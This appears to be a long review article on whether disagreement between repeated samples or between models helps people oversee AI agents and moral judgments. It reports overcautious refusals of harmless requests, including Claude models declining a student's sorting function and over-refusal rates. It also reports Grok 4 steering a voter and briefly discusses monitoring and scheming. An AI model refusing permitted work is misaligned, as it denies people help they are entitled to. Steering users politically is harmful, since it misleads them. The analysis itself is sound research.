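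Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 samples per question. On SWE-bench and on questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety, error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Because harder tasks take longer, the researchers also compared the shorter half of attempts at each task with the longer half. The longer attempts had higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy. Model size had no consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions, but about the same or higher on the hardest.

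This would help an overseer, because repeated runs would expose a larger share of the failures on long tasks. It seems to conflict with Mehta's description of agents' errors as systematic, and with Althoubi's finding that reasoning concentrates errors. But Mehta's runs were only about five steps long, and Althoubi's index leaves out correct answers. If a model is right half the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, its errors are fully concentrated but its samples still disagree.

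In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM points out that a model with tiny variance and even smaller bias would count as highly incoherent by the paper's measure, even though it would almost never fail. RobertM also argues that incoherence stayed the same or fell with model size in most of the experiments, and that the paper effectively rules out deceptive scheming by assumption.

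In the comments on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, one of the researchers replied that scheming would count as bias, because a scheming model would consistently reach the same unwanted outcome. The researcher also described the link between task length and what they had called "coherence" as far more robust than any link with model size. The researchers conceded that "coherence" was a confusing name for what they had measured, and revised their blog post.

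*Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* questions the comparison within tasks, arguing that a long chain of reasoning may justify more of the possible answers than a short one, which would be a property of the questions rather than the models. *The “Hot Mess” paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

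An overseer can use disagreement without knowing its cause, so RobertM's point about shares matters more here. If total error rises from 10% to 40% on longer tasks while the systematic share falls from half to a quarter, systematic error still doubles, from 5% to 10%. Hägele and colleagues also believe that their tasks involved no serious mismatch between what training rewarded and what people wanted. Where such a mismatch exists, they worry that bias would dominate as models improve, and repeated runs would then agree on the wrong outcome.

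### Why overseers often can't repeat a run

Comparing runs makes sense only if they start from the same situation. Mehta's tools never changed the documents, so each run was independent. But if an agent deletes a table from a database, the next run starts without that table. Hägele and colleagues call combining several attempts impractical for agents acting in the world, because people usually can't return the world to its earlier state. An overseer can let the agent try a task on a copy of a database or a folder of files, but this isn't possible when the task affects people, such as those who receive the agent's emails.

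A small error rate also matters more when actions are irreversible. If 1% of the actions that pass a check are harmful, and the errors are independent, an agent that takes 100 such actions has a 63% chance of doing harm at least once. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) argues that no confidence threshold is enough by itself for destructive commands, such as erasing files or dropping a database table. It recommends that agents run read-only commands first.

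Even where repetition is possible, runs may take different actions and all succeed. Llama followed four or more different action sequences on 104 of Mehta's questions, and its majority answer was right on 76 of them. An overseer who reviewed every question with varied actions would mostly be reviewing correct work. Yagubyan found no significant link between success and variation in the arguments agents gave their tools, such as the wording of a search. That result doesn't show that such variation is safe when an agent deletes files, because the argument determines which file is deleted.

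Runs can also differ because the instructions are unclear. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) examines why agents that operate a desktop computer may succeed at a task once but fail when they repeat it. It attributes this partly to ambiguous tasks, along with chance and changes in the agent's strategy. The remedy for an ambiguous task is to ask the user what they meant.

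Finally, three runs cost three times as much as one. Mehta puts the cost of three HotpotQA runs at 3 to 15 cents, but tripling the cost and computing time could be prohibitive for an agent that works for hours.

### Checking the next action

An overseer can pause the agent and sample its next action several times instead of repeating a whole run. The software carries out the action only if the samples agree, so the check happens before the action has any effect. This shows uncertainty about the current step, but doesn't reveal a plan that has been wrong from the start.

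Recent experiments have measured uncertainty from the token probabilities of a single generated action, which takes less computation than repeated sampling. In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) recorded 2,411 steps of an agent doing household tasks in a text-based simulation and had GPT-5.2 judge whether each step was sensible. Uncertainty about the action distinguished sensible steps from the others with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71, compared with 0.60 to 0.68 for uncertainty about the reasoning before it.

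They then let a small model act by default and passed a step to a larger model when the small model's uncertainty exceeded a threshold. Passing on about 15% of steps was enough to match the larger model working alone. With Qwen3-80B as the small model and GPT-5.2 as the large one, success rose from 68% to 81%. Choosing steps at random, with the same target number of calls to GPT-5.2, raised it to 77%, so most of the gain came from the larger model's help and the rest from choosing when to use it.

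Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, show why choosing when to help an agent is hard. They took 1,864 runs in simulated environments and replayed each one many times. Each time, they added advice or a correction after a different step and let the agent finish. The roughly 82,000 alternative endings show where help would have changed the result.

On tasks that required writing code to operate simulated apps, 14 uncertainty scores together identified failing runs with an AUROC of up to 0.73. But the scores were poor at showing where to intervene. Within a failed run, the best single score had a median rank correlation of only 0.15 with how much help at each step would have improved the result. Intervening when no help was needed also did harm. At a random step of a successful run, it lowered the average score (1 for success, 0 for failure) by up to 0.14 for one model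 and 0.32 for the other.

A high score can therefore justify reviewing a run, but the reviewer still has to find the step to correct. Li and colleagues did better with a monitor trained on the measured effects of intervening. It raised performance by an average of 7.8 points compared with leaving the agents alone. Because of the extra computation, they didn't test methods that sample each action repeatedly, so their results don't show how well those methods would work.

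### Comparing plans

An agent can also write several plans before acting. If the plans call for different actions, a person can choose between them or clarify the task. The survey *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) describes this as a benefit of measuring uncertainty early, since the agent can pause, ask for guidance or plan again instead of carrying out a faulty action.

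Evidence from completed runs is mixed. Yagubyan's results suggest that comparing the tools named in each plan could be informative. But in Mehta's test, agreement on the first two actions was little help in predicting the final answer. A plan written before the agent has seen any results might be no more informative than those early actions.

### Comparing what programs do

Programs are easier to compare than plans, because an overseer can run them on the same inputs. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, start from the fact that if a task has one correct output for each input, two programs that give different outputs can't both be right. The chance that at least one of two programs is wrong is at most twice the chance that a single program is wrong. Therefore:

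disagreement rate ≤ 2 × error rate

If pairs of programs disagree on 30% of inputs, their average error rate must be at least 15%, but the disagreement sets no upper limit on it.

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on two sets of short programming tasks, generating ten programs per task. Disagreement identified 69% of the tasks with errors on one set and 66% on the other, with no false alarms. Generating 50 programs per task raised the detection rate by only eight points. Avoiding false alarms depends on the task having a single correct behaviour. A vague request could cause them by producing different programs that are all acceptable.

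Running the code is sometimes impractical, for example when it needs a private database. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Entropy*, adapted semantic entropy to such cases. The usual test of whether two texts entail each other was nearly useless for code because it put almost all programs in one group. They instead asked a language model whether two programs would give the same outputs for all valid inputs. Entropy over these groups had AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for Python, 0.63 to 0.70 for Java and 0.67 to 0.84 for SQL database queries. They still prefer running the programs when good tests and a safe environment are available.

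Sampling from different models can help when one model keeps writing the same faulty program. Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, generated six programs per problem and looked at problems where at least three were wrong. When one model wrote all six, at least five behaved in the same wrong way on 31% of these problems for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B. When each model wrote three of the six, the share fell to 6%.

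At a threshold that accepted only 5% of the problems where the chosen program was wrong, entropy across programs from both models accepted 72% of the problems where it was right, compared with 40% when Qwen3-8B supplied all the programs. The advantage of using two models was smaller when they came from the same family. Pairing the larger gpt-oss-120B with gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference to how closely entropy tracked correctness.

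An agent about to change a database could use the same approach. It would write several versions of the script, run each on a separate copy of the database, and change the real one only if the results matched. This would catch an error in one version that deleted the wrong customers, but it would miss the problem if the agent misunderstood the request and every version deleted the same wrong customers.

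## Does a model waver when a moral question is hard?

Models sometimes waver on hard moral questions. When a model's moral verdicts vary between samples, rewording the question is more likely to overturn them, so the variation carries some information. But many recent models answer moral dilemmas the same way nearly every time, even dilemmas that divide physicians. An overseer therefore can't take a steady answer as a sign that a question is easy.

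Because there are no agreed answers to score this variation against, researchers have compared it with other signs of difficulty, such as how much people disagree or whether the model's verdict changes when the question is reworded.

### Marginal action entropy

In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) gave 28 models 1,367 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In 687 of them, one action was clearly better, such as braking for a pedestrian instead of accelerating. In the other 680, neither action was clearly better. In one of these, the choice is whether to help a terminally ill mother who is in constant pain end her life.

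The researchers sampled answers at a temperature of 1 and grouped them by which of the two actions they favoured. Action entropy is the entropy of the two groups' shares of the answers. It is semantic entropy with the two actions as the groups of meaning.

A model's choice can also depend on how the question is put. Scherrer and colleagues therefore asked each question in six forms, combining three phrasings with both orders of the two actions. They averaged the shares over the six forms and took the entropy of the average, which they call marginal action entropy. With two actions and base-2 logarithms, it runs from 0 bits, when a model always picks the same action, to 1 bit, when it picks each half the time. It follows from the definitions that:

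marginal action entropy = average entropy within a form + divergence between forms

The divergence (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) is zero when the model's shares are the same in every form. Three imaginary models show why both terms matter:

| Model | Chooses action A when A comes first | Chooses action A when A comes second | Average entropy within a form | Marginal action entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
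| Always chooses A | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Always chooses the first option | 100% | 0% | 0 | 1 |
| Chooses at random | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 |

An overseer who repeats a question in a single form measures only the entropy within that form, so the model that always chooses the first option looks as settled as the one that always chooses A. Three of OpenAI's smaller models came close to behaving like the model that always chooses the first option. They were confident within each form, but their answers changed with the phrasing and the order of the options, even in the easy scenarios.

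Most of the 28 models were uncertain about the ambiguous scenarios. But seven, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, usually had a clear preference, with an average marginal entropy of 0.7 bits, or roughly an 80–20 split.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) applied the measure to o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. All four mostly repeated their answers, with o3 varying the most. But when the researchers paraphrased their 300 moral and opinion questions, at least one model changed its stance on 155 of them, which means that each model changed its stance on at least 12.9% of the questions on average. An overseer with ten samples would probably learn more by spreading them over several wordings and both option orders than by asking the same question ten times.

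### Spread and fragile verdicts

The best evidence that a model's wavering on moral questions is meaningful comes from *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026). They collected 2,939 everyday disputes from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models judged each dispute. They could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information.

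The researchers drew 15 verdicts on each of 200 disputes at a temperature of 0.4. They measured the spread as entropy divided by its maximum, so scores run from 0 to 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rewrote the disputes without changing the underlying conflict. Some rewrites altered a trivial detail such as the weather, and others retold the story from a different point of view. In a separate test, the researchers kept the story and instructions the same but moved the instructions to the system prompt, which sets up a conversation before the user's first message.

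| Model | Average entropy | Verdicts changed by trivial edits | By a new point of view | By moving the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.043 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.055 | 7.1% | 22.8% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.093 | 7.6% | 30.2% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.157 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 19% |

Even a single dissenting verdict among 15 gives a score of about 0.15, so GPT-4.1 must have given the same verdict every time on at least 70% of the disputes. The low temperature probably contributed.

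Each model changed its verdict more often on the disputes where its entropy was higher. To keep the two measurements separate, van Nuenen and Sachdeva calculated entropy from 14 runs and counted changes against the verdict in the remaining run. The correlation ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 0.37 to 0.71, but the lower figures are safer because of the split between runs. Squaring the lower correlations gives the share of variation in how often verdicts changed that entropy accounts for, which is 5% to 24%.

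In the researchers' statistical model, the verdict had a 35–55% chance of changing in a dispute with an entropy of 0.4, compared with 15–25% at an entropy of 0.05. An overseer can therefore use entropy to find verdicts that are more likely to change, but many low-entropy verdicts change too.

A changed verdict can be reasonable. Some rewrites added that other people had taken the narrator's side, or that the other party had done this kind of thing before, and a careful judge might give such facts some weight. Verdicts that changed with the viewpoint are harder to defend, because those rewrites added no facts. Changing the viewpoint overturned 24.3% of verdicts across the four models. Trivial edits overturned 7.5%, which is within the range of how often the models' verdicts varied between runs on the original text.

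In one dispute, a man questioned his girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her severely anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him.

Entropy was a poor guide to which model was more reliable. GPT-4.1 had the lowest entropy of the four models but was by far the most sensitive to where the instructions were placed. The placement test used 100 disputes, selected to have equal numbers of each kind of verdict, so the percentages would differ on an ordinary mix of disputes. An overseer should still compare a model's entropy with its own entropy on other questions, not with another model's.

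Models that reason at length before answering were not much steadier. Four of them changed 19.4% of their verdicts in a test that varied the prompt format. Rechecking in their written reasoning was a useful sign of inconsistency. Verdicts agreed across all three prompt formats 37.9% of the time when the model rechecked its conclusion under every format, compared with 76.2% when it never did. A language model identified the rechecking, and its labels matched human labels 87% of the time.

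### Dilemmas that divide physicians

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models waver where experts disagree. They wrote 50 clinical cases, each with two medically reasonable recommendations that serve different values (the patient's autonomy, the patient's benefit, the avoidance of harm, and justice). In one psychiatric emergency, holding the patient involuntarily protects them from harm but overrides their wishes. Twenty-five US physicians answered every case once, and 12 models answered every case ten times at a temperature of 1.

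The physicians' median entropy was 0.855 bits, equivalent to an 18-to-7 split. The median was zero for 11 of the 12 models. A typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten on 82% of the cases.

The few cases on which models varied were not the ones that divided the physicians. The correlation between a model's entropy and the physicians' ranged from −0.18 to 0.29 and averaged −0.005. The models' entropy also did not rise with the number of values at stake (the correlation was −0.13, which could easily be chance). An overseer who sent cases to a person when the samples disagreed would have sent few, and would have been no more likely to send a contested case than any other.

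The result about the number of values is weak evidence on its own. With 50 cases, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 in either direction to be statistically significant, and each case could involve only two to four values. Models that nearly always score zero also leave little variation to predict.

The gap between the models and the physicians may not be a sign of overconfidence, because it compares one model with 25 people. A single physician who answered the same case ten times might also give the same answer each time. The same objection applies to *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), which reports that Claude 4.5 and GPT models split nearly evenly on moral choices far less often than people do (a score of at most 0.2, compared with 0.6 for people).

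### Who should get the kidney?

The comparison is fairer if respondents can say that they can't decide. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, offered this option for 14 pairs of patients who both needed the only available kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants.

When respondents had to choose which patient should get a kidney, people went against the majority choice 17.3% of the time, while eight models did so between 0.2% and 6.2% of the time. When respondents could also choose to flip a coin, people used that option across most of the scenarios, but the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than any other model, but still far less than people did. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

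Three of the same researchers later found almost the reverse. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), respondents could give a kidney to either of two patients or decide at random. One patient had a history of heavy drinking, smoking or drug use, and the other did not. About two-thirds of people chose the patient without that history. The researchers also tested 12 models, seven of them with reasoning both on and off, and most of these 19 configurations chose "decide randomly" in nearly every response.

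The wording of the option doesn't explain the difference, because the result held when the researchers changed it to "flip a coin". They attribute it to the scenario. The two patients differed in only one respect, and the models rated it unfair to choose on that basis. Their average rating was 5.6 on a seven-point scale of unfairness, compared with 3.9 for people.

The two studies together show that the spread of a model's answers is separate from its stated indecision. A model that answers "decide randomly" ten times out of ten has an entropy of 0, the same as a model that always picks the first patient. An overseer who wants to know when a model considers a choice too close to call therefore has to read the answers, not just measure their spread.

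### Why the answers are so steady

A model's answers could be steady because it has a settled view, because training made it sound decisive, or because the question's format forces a choice. The experiments give some support to each explanation.

Option order probably doesn't explain the clinical results. Chandak and colleagues randomised the order of the two recommendations, so if the order changed between queries, a preference for whichever was listed first would have made the answers vary. The instruction to choose doesn't explain the results either, since about 99% of responses still recommended one of the two options without it.

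But the models in that test could still see both recommendations, and a list of answers may itself lead them to choose one. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the models only the story, without instructions or a list of verdicts, 21% of the responses reached no verdict, compared with 2% when the usual instructions were in the system prompt. The share of responses that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% under the standard prompt to 9.2% with only the story. The exact figures are uncertain, because two people who sorted 100 of the free responses into the five verdicts agreed on only 66% of them. Even so, some of the decisiveness researchers measure must come from their own questionnaires.

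A settled view should stay the same when a case is reworded and respond when its facts change. Chandak and colleagues tested this on three frontier models. Paraphrasing the value-laden sentences changed fewer than 9% of decisions, even when the paraphrase replaced every word. Rerunning the original cases changed 3%. Reversing what those sentences implied about the values changed 23%, so the decisions depended on more than the wording. But about three-quarters stayed the same after the reversal, so other details of the case, or the models' default tendencies, must have mattered more.

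The evidence that models learn to sound decisive in training is partly circumstantial. Scherrer and colleagues noticed that the models with clear preferences in ambiguous scenarios had mostly been trained on human preferences, while the undecided open models had only been trained to follow instructions on academic tasks. The decisive models were also larger, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training. The pattern is consistent with the overconfidence that Nakkiran and colleagues found in instruction-following models on factual questions.

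Dickerson and colleagues changed how four open models answer by training them on 3,960 decisions from a kidney experiment in which people could flip a coin instead of choosing. Before training, none of the models ever chose the coin. Afterwards they chose it often, but more than 60% of their undecided answers came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had not. Part of this mismatch is unavoidable, because people hesitate over different cases. Still, training a model to hesitate more often would increase the spread of its answers or its stated indecision without necessarily making either a better guide to which questions are hard.

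The models' explanations may show more than their decisions. In the clinical study, the explanations mentioned 86% of the relevant values on average, with both sides weighted equally, before the models gave their usual recommendation. Entropy over the final recommendations doesn't capture this discussion. But using the explanations as a signal would be premature, because every case in the study was a dilemma, so the result doesn't show that models discuss easy cases differently. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) also found that models' moral explanations draw on a narrower range of values than people's, regardless of how much people agree on the dilemma.

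### Refusals

Models sometimes decline to answer, and common measures of disagreement score refusals in opposite ways. When a model gave no valid answer to one form of a question, Scherrer and colleagues recorded a 50–50 split, so a model that refused every time would count as completely undecided. With semantic entropy, the refusals would all fall in one group and the same model would score 0, meaning no disagreement. The researchers avoided most of the problem by instructing models not to refuse, which an overseer of a deployed model may not want to do.

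Refusals can also be unstable. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) studied harmless requests that look risky. They generated five paraphrases for each of 2,000 requests, filtered them for similar meaning, and ended up with about 10,000 prompts. They then compared each prompt a model refused with the five most similar prompts it accepted.

The "confusion" score combines three differences between a refused prompt and its accepted neighbours: how the model represents their words, the probabilities it gives those words, and how predictable each prompt as a whole is to the model. A refusal counts as severely confused if its score is at least 0.75.

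| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Refusals that were severely confused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 50.1% |
| o3 | 8.2% | 29.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.3% | 41.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.8% | 6.1% |

Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B refused equally often, but their refusals had very different scores, so a developer who tracked only the refusal rate would miss the difference.

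The score measures inconsistency only indirectly, because it doesn't count how often a model accepts one version of a request and refuses another. The filter for similar meaning was also fairly loose, so some pairs may differ in ways that matter. Anonto and colleagues conclude that confusion is greatest when a model refuses low-risk paraphrases, but their breakdown suggests that the amount of shared wording may matter more than the risk. Among close paraphrases that shared few words with the original request, the share of severely confused refusals was about the same for low-risk prompts (27%) as for high-risk ones (28%). It was 59% for low-risk prompts that shared many words with the original.

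The researchers ran every prompt at temperature 0, so all of the instability came from rewording. An overseer who repeated one prompt would have seen none of it. To find out whether a refusal is arbitrary, the overseer has to rephrase the request.

Steady refusals cause a different problem for detecting harmful requests through the conflict they might create between a model's safety training and its tendency to follow instructions. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes a small experiment, run mostly by AI agents, in which a variant of semantic entropy missed most harmful requests because well-trained models refused them all in much the same way. These misses do little harm in themselves, since the model has already refused. But a model that complied with a harmful request on every sample would also score 0, so an overseer has to read the request or the reply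 to distinguish refusal from compliance.

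## Does disagreement between models show where values or rules are unsettled?

Disagreement between models often shows that a written rule is unclear or that two rules conflict. It is a weaker guide to unsettled questions of value, because models from different developers tend to weigh values similarly and can agree on questions that divide people.

A model specification, such as OpenAI's published Model Spec, is a developer's written statement of how its models should behave. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the Model Spec as a document that changes as OpenAI finds new cases that need rules. Disagreement between models is one possible way to find those cases.

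### Stress-testing the rules

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave models requests that set two worthwhile values against each other. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Three models turned the pairs into requests and also wrote versions in which the user clearly favoured one of the values. In one, a user about to address a company board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that cloud computing will halve IT costs. The process produced over 410,000 scenarios, including a varied subset of 300,000.

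Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. The scoring had three steps:

1. For each of the two values, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible responses, from strongly opposing the value (0) to strongly favouring it (6).
2. A model matched each answer to a point on each scale.
3. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each value and used the larger one as the measure of disagreement.

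The threshold for high disagreement was a standard deviation of 1.5, which occurs if six models score 5 on a value and six score 2. At or above this threshold, at least two models must be three or more points apart. More than 70,000 scenarios showed substantial disagreement across most of the models.

Zhang and colleagues then checked whether five OpenAI models had followed the Model Spec. Three judge models read the whole document and marked each answer as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. An answer counted as flagged if at least two judges marked it either non-compliant or ambiguous.

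| 1,000 scenarios drawn from | Judges passed all five answers | Judges flagged at least one | Judges flagged all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

When the researchers sorted scenarios more finely by how much the OpenAI models disagreed, the judges flagged all five answers in 9.7% of the scenarios with the most disagreement and 0.7% of those with the least.

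The judges flagged at least one answer more often when the answers differed, which is unsurprising because a wider range of answers is more likely to include a bad one. The last column is more informative because a wider range should also be more likely to include an acceptable answer. If all five fail, the rules may leave no acceptable answer. Alternatively, borderline requests may both divide the models and make the judges stricter.

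A developer looking for such cases would have to review about 20 high-disagreement scenarios to find one, compared with about 90 scenarios chosen at random. Even so, most of the high-disagreement scenarios would have at least one answer that passes.

### Contradictions, vague wording and outliers

Zhang and colleagues read examples to find out why the models disagreed. In some scenarios, the Model Spec's instruction to assume that users have good intentions contradicted its restrictions on dangerous information. If a request could serve either legitimate research or a harmful purpose, and the document doesn't list that risk, a model breaks one of these rules whether it helps or refuses.

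In other scenarios, the wording was vague. When a user asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one model emphasised fairness and another the market. The judges faulted both for not taking an objective point of view, but it is hard to say what that would be on this question.

Sometimes the problem was a single model. Zhang and colleagues called an answer an outlier if its score differed by at least four points from the scores of at least nine of the other eleven models. In one outlier, Grok 4 told an undecided voter to vote for Kamala Harris. Outliers could also be too cautious, as when Claude models declined to write a short sorting function for a student with an assignment due the next day. In these cases the model needs correcting, but the rules may be fine.

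Models can also disagree without breaking any rule. When asked how to build tools for self-defence, all five OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The judges rated every answer as compliant. Zhang and colleagues consider this a gap in the Model Spec, which doesn't distinguish the more helpful answers from bare refusals. A developer might reasonably leave some of these differences alone.

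Models can also agree where the rules are unsettled, which is harder to detect. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues argue that these refusals broke the Model Spec's rule that models should present views from any point on a spectrum of opinion. Someone else could argue that its rules on factual accuracy justify refusing. The Model Spec is open to dispute here, but comparing the models' answers would not have revealed that.

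### Judges who read the rules differently

The judges' verdicts are themselves uncertain. On average, two judges agreed on 72% of answers. Given how often each of them flagged answers, they would have agreed on about 52% by chance. Fleiss' kappa expresses agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible:

(0.72 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.42

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement. The results depend heavily on how the researchers combined the judges' verdicts. All five answers failed in 9.7% of the scenarios with the most disagreement under majority vote, but in 49.4% of them when one judge's objection was enough to flag an answer.

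Zhang and colleagues found that the judges disagreed mostly because they read the rules differently, not because they were careless. In one case, a user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini 2.5 Pro approved of the refusal because the Model Spec allows a model to push back politely, as a conscientious employee might. Claude 4 Sonnet objected because the Model Spec lets users transform their own text. Such a split points to where the rules need clarifying, but it also means the judges can't reliably tell whether the model broke them.

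### Looking for conflicts in the text

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, argue that looking for disagreement between models can be a misleading way to find contradictions in a specification. Models may behave differently because of their training or capabilities, or because their developer used different versions of the specification. And if every model resolves a contradiction in the same way, comparing them will not reveal it.

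Xie and colleagues therefore searched the text of the Model Spec for conflicting rules. They used AI to divide it into 405 rules and group related rules that had the same level of authority. They then used a model to look for pairs of rules where, in some concrete situation, no single answer could satisfy both. The model flagged 13 conflicts, and the researchers confirmed five by hand. In one, a user asks a model to add comments to code that contains a syntax error, and to return only the code. Under one rule the model should leave everything else unchanged, but under another the code it produces should run.

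In a blog post with the same title as their paper, Zhang and colleagues report thousands of contradictions and ambiguities, far more than five. But they counted scenarios, and one pair of conflicting rules can affect many requests. A developer would benefit from both searching the text and comparing models' behaviour, because the search can find conflicts that every model handles the same way, while the comparison shows which unclear rules lead to different treatment of users.

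### Does clearer wording make models agree?

If unclear rules cause disagreement, clarifying them should reduce it. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with 56 rules adapted from an earlier constitution, Anthropic's name for its written principles for Claude. Five open models judged whether responses in real conversations followed each rule. For 20 of the rules, the models' verdicts were split in more than half of the conversations. For a rule requiring responses to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they were split in more than 85%.

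He and colleagues took the five most disputed rules and told all the models to interpret them using the same one of twelve approaches borrowed from law, such as reading the rule narrowly. Disagreement generally fell, although for some rules only a few of the approaches helped. Giving every model the same instruction makes their verdicts more consistent, but it doesn't show that the rule's writers intended that interpretation. He and colleagues also note that legislators sometimes choose broad wording on purpose so that a law can adapt to new circumstances.

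*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) provides the best evidence that models and people have trouble with the same ambiguities. The researchers drew 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies that sort texts into two categories. Thirteen models and three people independently classified the texts using the same written instructions. The models disagreed with each other much more on texts that the people also disagreed about. When the researchers clarified an underspecified set of instructions, agreement rose among the people and between people and the more capable models.

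The three people were the researchers, who had drafted the instructions with help from GPT-5.5, one of the models tested. However, the main findings held when they used the original, more detailed instructions from three studies. The researchers suggest using disagreement between models to choose which texts a person should review, then using those cases to improve the instructions.

Disagreement between strong models is better evidence of an unclear rule than a weak model's disagreement with a strong one. The 2026 paper *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* examined 191 disagreements among Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro over how to label conversations under one detailed set of rules. A manual check of a random sample found that most were genuinely ambiguous. The models cited different but real provisions, and a person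 could choose between them only by first deciding how suspicious to be of the user. The smaller GPT-5.4 Nano reacted to harmful-looking keywords and ignored the exceptions, so in 93% of its disagreements with Claude Opus, it flagged something that Opus had not.

Before publishing a rule, its drafter may want to know how people will interpret it. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, score a rule by asking raters whether it permits each of a set of cases. If x is the average probability the raters give to "yes", a case scores 4x(1 − x), which is 0 when all are certain of the same answer and 1 when they are evenly split. As with the ensembles described earlier, the score combines each rater's doubt about what the rule implies with disagreement between raters who read it differently, and the formula can separate the two.

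Dong and colleagues also replaced the human raters with one model playing 30 different people. On 20 university speech policies, the simulated scores had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the human raters' scores. This was better than asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy was, but not good enough for a drafter to skip consulting people.

### Do models split on the moral questions that divide people?

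Models sometimes disagree on the same moral questions as people. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five frontier models on 100 scenarios, and all five reached the same verdict on 79. The other 21 included pushing someone off a footbridge to save others, torturing a suspect to find a bomb, and editing inherited human genes. Philosophers have long disagreed about all three. The study singled out these 21 scenarios because the models disagreed on them, and it did not measure how much people disagreed about them.

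*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) also provides some evidence from law. Models answered "Unknown/Hard to Say" more often on questions where three human annotators agreed less. However, this result is about how often models said they were undecided, not how often they disagreed with each other.

A direct comparison with public opinion is less encouraging. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* used 1,618 everyday dilemmas that Reddit users had judged acceptable or unacceptable. A panel of models matched the share of people giving each verdict better than any single model did, but it matched well only when most people agreed. When people were split almost evenly, the panel's share was off by about 30 percentage points. For instance, if half of the people approved, about 80% of the panel's verdicts might be approvals. An overseer who used the panel's vote to gauge public opinion would think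 such a question nearly settled.

### Sixteen models and 1.69 readings

If models disagree because a question has several good answers, they should disagree more on questions with more good answers. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues, 2026) tested this with psychotherapy cases, which therapists can reasonably interpret in different ways. Sixteen models from ten families each wrote 30 interpretations of each of 15 fictional cases. Removing faulty outputs left 7,082 texts.

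They measured variety with the Vendi Score, an "effective number" that shows how many completely different texts would be as varied as the ones in the set. Software first converts each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The calculation then works as follows:

1. Measure the similarity of every pair of texts, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, and arrange the results in a square table.
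2. Calculate the table's eigenvalues, which show how the texts' content is spread over independent directions, and divide them by the number of texts so that they add up to 1.
3. Take the entropy of these shares, H, and calculate e^H.

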